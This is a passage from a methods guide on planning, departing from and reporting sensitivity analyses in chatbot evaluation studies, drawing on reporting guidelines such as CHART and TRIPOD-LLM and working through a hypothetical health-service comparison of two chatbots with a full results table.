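| | Both | 6.6 | 4.1 to 8.5 | 97% |
| RAG at least as faithful to its sources | First | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 94% |
| | Both | 0.7 | −1.5 to 2.0 | 66% |

The two checks agree on the direction of every difference but not on the strength of the evidence. With the first judge alone, both bootstrap intervals clear their thresholds, while both Bayesian probabilities fall just short of 95%. The second prediction rests on only three questions, on which RAG led by 1, 3 and 2 points. Every resample of three positive numbers has a positive average, so the bootstrap could not have cast doubt on the direction of this difference. The Bayesian check is the better guide here because it allows for the possibility that RAG would have trailed on other questions.

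Cochran kept the registered verdict that the second prediction was supported, but also reported that the second judge's results alone would have refuted it. The third prediction, that the wiki would be cheaper per question, failed because the wiki used about 21 times as many tokens as RAG.

### Departing from the plan

Few studies go exactly as planned, and Vaccaro accepts departures if researchers disclose and justify them. Readers need to know what the researchers planned, what they did instead and why, and which results they had seen when they decided. Where possible, readers also need the result with and without the change.

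*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) sets a clear standard for changing a preregistered plan. The researchers could make a change without a new registration only if it did not affect the requests, the reading of replies, the scoring or the order of calls. An appendix gives the date of each departure, the reason for it and the outputs the researchers had seen. They made two exceptions to their own rule, once letting a run continue when a check should have stopped it and once settling an ambiguous definition after seeing the outputs. The reading they chose counted one claim as failed instead of inconclusive, and they report the totals under both readings. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) records planned departures in numbered amendments, each with a note of what was known at the time.

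Some departures from the plan matter much more than others. In Cochran's study, neither system was supposed to start answering before registration, but the wiki run began 77 minutes too early, so somebody could have seen its answers before the plan became final. The damage was probably small, because the questions and scoring rules had been fixed for nearly two days and the judges started only after registration. Cochran gives all these times, so readers can decide for themselves. The second judge also scored all 13 questions instead of the planned three, but this was harmless because the averaging rule applied either way.

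Gringras's departure was more serious. The plan ruled out using pilot data in the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores behind one set of results came from a pilot. Those results may partly reflect data that helped shape the study, and disclosing this doesn't remove the problem. In this set, the average gap between what patients and doctors were told was 0.38 on a five-level scale. A separate judge, which graded the models' responses more widely, found a gap of 0.22, which deserves more weight.

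Clerical errors can also weaken a registration. For *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026), researchers settled on two runs per condition but uploaded an old draft that specified three. The registry, the Open Science Framework, doesn't allow registered files to be replaced, so they published the final plan separately and explained the difference. Comparing the upload with the final plan before submitting it could have caught the error in a few minutes.

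Following a plan perfectly doesn't protect a study from faulty materials. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, a programming mistake led models to audit the wrong program in 384 cases. Automatic checks correctly confirmed that every condition used the same code, but didn't detect that it was the wrong program.

Cochran found a similar fault in an analysis added after the results were known. The analysis tested whether each claim in an answer followed from the passage it cited. At first, 40% of the wiki's cited claims were supported, compared with 19% of RAG's. But the software had cut passages off at 1,500 characters, which shortened the evidence for 128 of RAG's 132 claims and none of the wiki's. With the full passages, 54% of RAG's claims were supported, compared with 42% of the wiki's. Cochran published both sets of figures and withdrew the conclusions based on the first.

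## Planning and reporting the checks in a chatbot study

Researchers can fit only a few sensitivity analyses into a chatbot study, so they need to choose them well and report them clearly. Reporting guidelines help mainly with the second task.

### What the guidelines cover

Researchers who study health advice from chatbots can follow the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems. *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, BMJ, 2025) explains the reasoning behind each subitem. The Collaborative asks researchers to report any sensitivity analyses, planned or post hoc, under subitem 9a (statistical methods) and to show which analyses were planned and which were post hoc under subitem 10a (results). It also asks them to provide a study protocol under subitem 12d, or to state that they didn't write one.

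Authors who read only the checklist could easily miss the request about sensitivity analyses. The checklist's line for 9a mentions statistical methods and "any evaluation of reproducibility", but sensitivity analyses appear only in the explanation. CHART's flow diagram likewise has a box for repeated queries and the discrepancies between them, but none for results under a different prompt or grader.

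CHART also sets out what authors should report but leaves them to decide which checks to run, so a study can comply in full without running any. To illustrate the checklist, the Collaborative invented a study of ChatGPT's advice on 60 cases of appendicitis. The example's entry for item 9a includes the sentence "We did not assess the reproducibility of responses." The Collaborative warns that the example is not a model of good methods, but the sentence is good reporting.

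*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of medical research, including studies that develop or tune a model. Its checklist has 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 items and 32 subitems apply to every kind of study. CHART better suits a study that only tests existing chatbots, because it has subitems on details such as the date and place of each query and whether each prompt had its own chat session.

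In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft with practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and analysing the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity analyses and warns that a statistical analysis may not account for variation caused by the prompt's format. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, want NIST to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. Repeated runs suit their research, which measures how consistently AI agents behave, but matter less to an evaluator who only needs a chatbot's average accuracy.

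NAAIMES, whose guidance builds on NIST's draft, asks evaluators to record each change they make when refining a prompt or scoring rubric, why they made it and how it affected the results. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators have to decide for themselves what a failed check means.

### What published studies do

CHART grew out of *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), a review of 137 studies found in an October 2023 search. Only three studies repeated their queries to see whether the results were consistent, three described testing their prompts, and 20 used standardised prompts. While 93 studies published all their prompts, only 65 published all the chatbots' replies, so outsiders could not regrade the full set of replies in more than half of the studies.

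A later review in a different field, *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), found that more studies repeated their queries. It examined 246 radiology studies published up to the end of 2024. Of these, 56 stated how many times they ran each query, and 51 ran it more than once. Only 28 of those 51, or 11% of all 246, analysed how well the repeated answers agreed.

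Suh and colleagues also compared studies from before and after 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. Reporting had not improved, and the share of studies that gave their full prompts fell from 52% to 30%. This is weak evidence on whether the guideline works, because the later studies came out within about five months of it and their authors had probably done much of the work before they could have read it.

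Neither review counted how many studies had registered a protocol. One recent study, *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, put 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis to five chatbots without registering a protocol. The researchers say they set their criteria and statistical methods before formally scoring the replies. That is better than setting them afterwards, but someone on the team could still have read the replies before the criteria and methods were set.

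Some studies that follow CHART still ask each question only once. In July 2026, *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* collected one reply to each question about irritable bowel syndrome. It followed CHART and stated that it had not assessed reproducibility. Readers of such a study know that the check is missing, but they can't tell whether asking the questions again would give similar results.

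When researchers do repeat their queries, the results can be hard to interpret. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, safety scores from two sessions two weeks apart matched for 83.3% of replies. But about 90% of replies had the top score in each session, so two unrelated sets of scores would have matched about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.02. Because the scores were so uniform, the comparison provides little evidence about whether a particular reply's safety was repeatable. *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome* reports that 14 of 16 accuracy ratings stayed the same in a second session, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 97%.

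Much larger designs are feasible. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* tested ten models on 45 descriptions of patients' symptoms, using three prompting strategies and repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 13,500 replies.

### Ranking the choices

Suppose the health service starts its study again with a proper plan. It wants to know how much more often A answers patients' questions correctly than B, under default settings and any ordinary instruction. A refusal counts as wrong because the patient gets no help. For the primary analysis, each chatbot will answer 200 questions, each from a different patient. It will answer every question five times with the original instruction, and one judge model will mark the replies. As before, differences under 3 points don't matter to the service.

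It first runs a pilot with 50 other questions, four times each, which gives 400 replies. It then lists the choices that could change the result and considers, for each one, how uncertain the right option is and how much the choice could change A's lead.

| Choice | Doubt about the right option | Possible effect on A's lead | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | High: two judges agreed equally well with doctors in the pilot | Large | Check |
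| Instruction | High: the app's designers have two versions | Several points | Check |
| Mix of topics | High: surveys put medicines at 25% or 10% of patients' questions | Large if A is much better on medicines | Check |
| Reference answers | Moderate: two doctors disagree on 12 questions | Up to 12 points | Check |
| Date of the test | Moderate: any week before the launch would do | Unknown | Check |
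| Unreadable replies | Moderate: either side could be at fault | About 1 point at most | Leave out |
| Formula for the interval | Low | None | Leave out |
| Temperature | None: patients will get the default | Unknown | Leave out |
| Credit for partly complete replies | None: patients need every essential fact | Large | Secondary analysis |

The service can often work out a check's largest possible effect without running it. In the pilot, no more than 1% of either chatbot's replies were unreadable. If that holds in the main study, counting them all as right instead of wrong can't move the lead by more than 1 point, so a check with a 3-point margin could not fail. The plan therefore brings this check back only if more than 3% of either chatbot's replies are unreadable. In contrast, each disputed reference answer can turn a question that only A got right into one that only B got right, which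 moves the lead by 1 point, so twelve of them could reverse the result.

The service can also remove some doubts before the study begins. Its two doctors write their reference answers separately and then discuss the differences. After the discussion they disagree on only 12 questions, for which the primary analysis uses the answers of the doctor with more experience in the topic.

### Six checks and their consequences

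All the choices marked "Check" pass the three screening questions. They address the same question as the primary analysis, could contradict it, and would leave real doubt if they did. The service adds a sixth check that changes the instruction and the judge together, in case the two interact. It registers the following plan before sending any of the 200 questions.

| Check | Passes if | If it fails |
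|---|---|---|
| Same set-up two weeks later | A leads, and its lead changes by less than 3 points | The claim covers only the original dates, and the service tests again before buying |
| New instruction | Same | The claim covers only the original instruction |
| Second judge | Same | The service names no winner until doctors have marked the replies on which the judges disagree |
| New instruction and second judge | A leads | If each change passes alone, the claim covers only the original instruction |
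| Medicines weighted at 10% | A leads, and its lead changes by less than 3 points | The service reports a lead for each mix of topics and no overall figure |
| Second doctor's answers to the 12 questions | Same | The service reports the lead as a range |

The combined check has a looser criterion because two acceptable changes of 2 points each could add up to 4. If only this check fails, both judges still put A ahead under the original instruction, so the doubt is about the new instruction.

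The plan also has to settle details that the researchers could otherwise choose later. It gives both instructions in full, the exact version of each judge, the topic weights, and the dates of every run. It requires the second judge to come from a company that doesn't make either chatbot or the first judge. The service will alternate between the two instructions on the same days.

Four of the six checks reuse saved replies. The other two, which use a new instruction and a later date, need 2,000 new replies each, in addition to the 2,000 for the primary analysis. Both judges mark the replies to the original and new instructions, and the first judge also marks the later replies, so the study needs 6,000 replies and 10,000 marks in total.

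A sound finding could still fail a check by chance. With five runs on each side and the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, the checks using the new instruction and the later date would each fail about 4% of the time even if those changes made no difference. The chance that at least one fails is therefore at most about 8%.

### A problem nobody foresaw

After calculating the main result, one of the doctors reads some of B's wrong answers and notices that B often assumes the patient lives in another country. For some questions, such as whether a pharmacist can sell a medicine without a prescription, the right answer depends on the country, and the question doesn't mention one. (CHART has authors report the city and country of their queries partly because local recommendations can affect how well a chatbot performs.)

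It isn't clear whether these answers should count against B. A patient who types the same question into the app might get the same wrong answer. But the designers may set up the app to tell the chatbot where the patient lives, and B would then probably get most of these questions right. The service therefore adds a check that drops the affected questions for both chatbots.

To avoid choosing questions by their results, the service asks a colleague who has not seen any marks to list which of the 200 questions have answers that depend on the country. The colleague finds eight. Before recalculating the lead, the service records the check, the date, the reason and the results it has already seen, and adopts the usual 3-point margin.

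Averaged over the five runs, A's lead of 6 points equals 12 questions. Suppose the eight questions account for 3 of those 12. Without them, the lead is 9 out of 192, or 4.7 points, and the check passes. It could have failed. If all eight had gone to A in every run, the lead would have fallen to 4 out of 192, or 2.1 points. The service also had reason to expect the check to weaken its finding, since the problem was found through B's mistakes. A reader can therefore give this pass more weight than most post hoc passes.

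### The results table

The service reports every check in one table, whether it passed or failed. The leads are in percentage points, and a negative lead means B was ahead.

| Choice changed | Reason | When decided | A's lead | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (primary analysis) | | Before data collection | 6.0 | 2.2 to 9.8 | |
| Date: two weeks later | Providers update their systems | Before data collection | 6.5 | 2.7 to 10.3 | Pass |
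| Instruction: new version | The app could use either | Before data collection | 5.0 | 1.2 to 8.8 | Pass |
| Judge: second model | Both judges match doctors equally well | Before data collection | 4.5 | 0.7 to 8.3 | Pass |
| Instruction and judge together | The two may interact | Before data collection | −2.0 | −5.8 to 1.8 | **Fail** |
| Topics: medicines at 10% | Two surveys disagree | Before data collection | 3.2 | −0.6 to 7.0 | Pass |
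| Reference answers: second doctor's | Doctors disagree on 12 questions | Before data collection | 4.0 | 0.2 to 7.8 | Pass |
| Questions: eight dropped | The right answer depends on the country | After the main result | 4.7 | 0.8 to 8.6 | Pass |

The intervals show how uncertain each lead is for patients' questions in general. They don't reliably show whether a check changed the result, because every row uses nearly the same questions and so shares much of the same uncertainty. Changing the instruction and the judge together moved the lead by 8 points, while two identical sets of five runs would typically differ by about 1.4, so chance is very unlikely to explain the change. A's lead disappears under this combination, but the data don't establish that B is better, because the interval for that row includes zero.

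The verdicts also don't show how close some of the results were. The check on the mix of topics passed by only 0.2 points, and it would have failed if medicines had made up 8% of questions in the second survey instead of 10%. The check's interval also includes zero, so if that survey is right, the study hasn't established that A is better. The service should say this in the text, although it can't change the verdict without abandoning the rule it registered.

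Alongside the table, the service publishes its protocol, all the prompts it tried in the pilot, and all 6,000 replies with their marks, so that critics can run their own checks.

Many readers will see only the abstract, where the service may have one sentence for the result and its checks. "The result was robust in six of seven sensitivity analyses" would be accurate but misleading, because it leaves out what the one failure was and counts a post hoc check as if it were planned. A faithful sentence would be longer: "With the original instruction, A answered more questions correctly than B (lead 6.0 points, 95% interval 2.2 to 9.8), and this held in five of six planned checks and one added later, but B led by 2.0 points when we changed both the instruction and the judge, so we make no claim about the new instruction."
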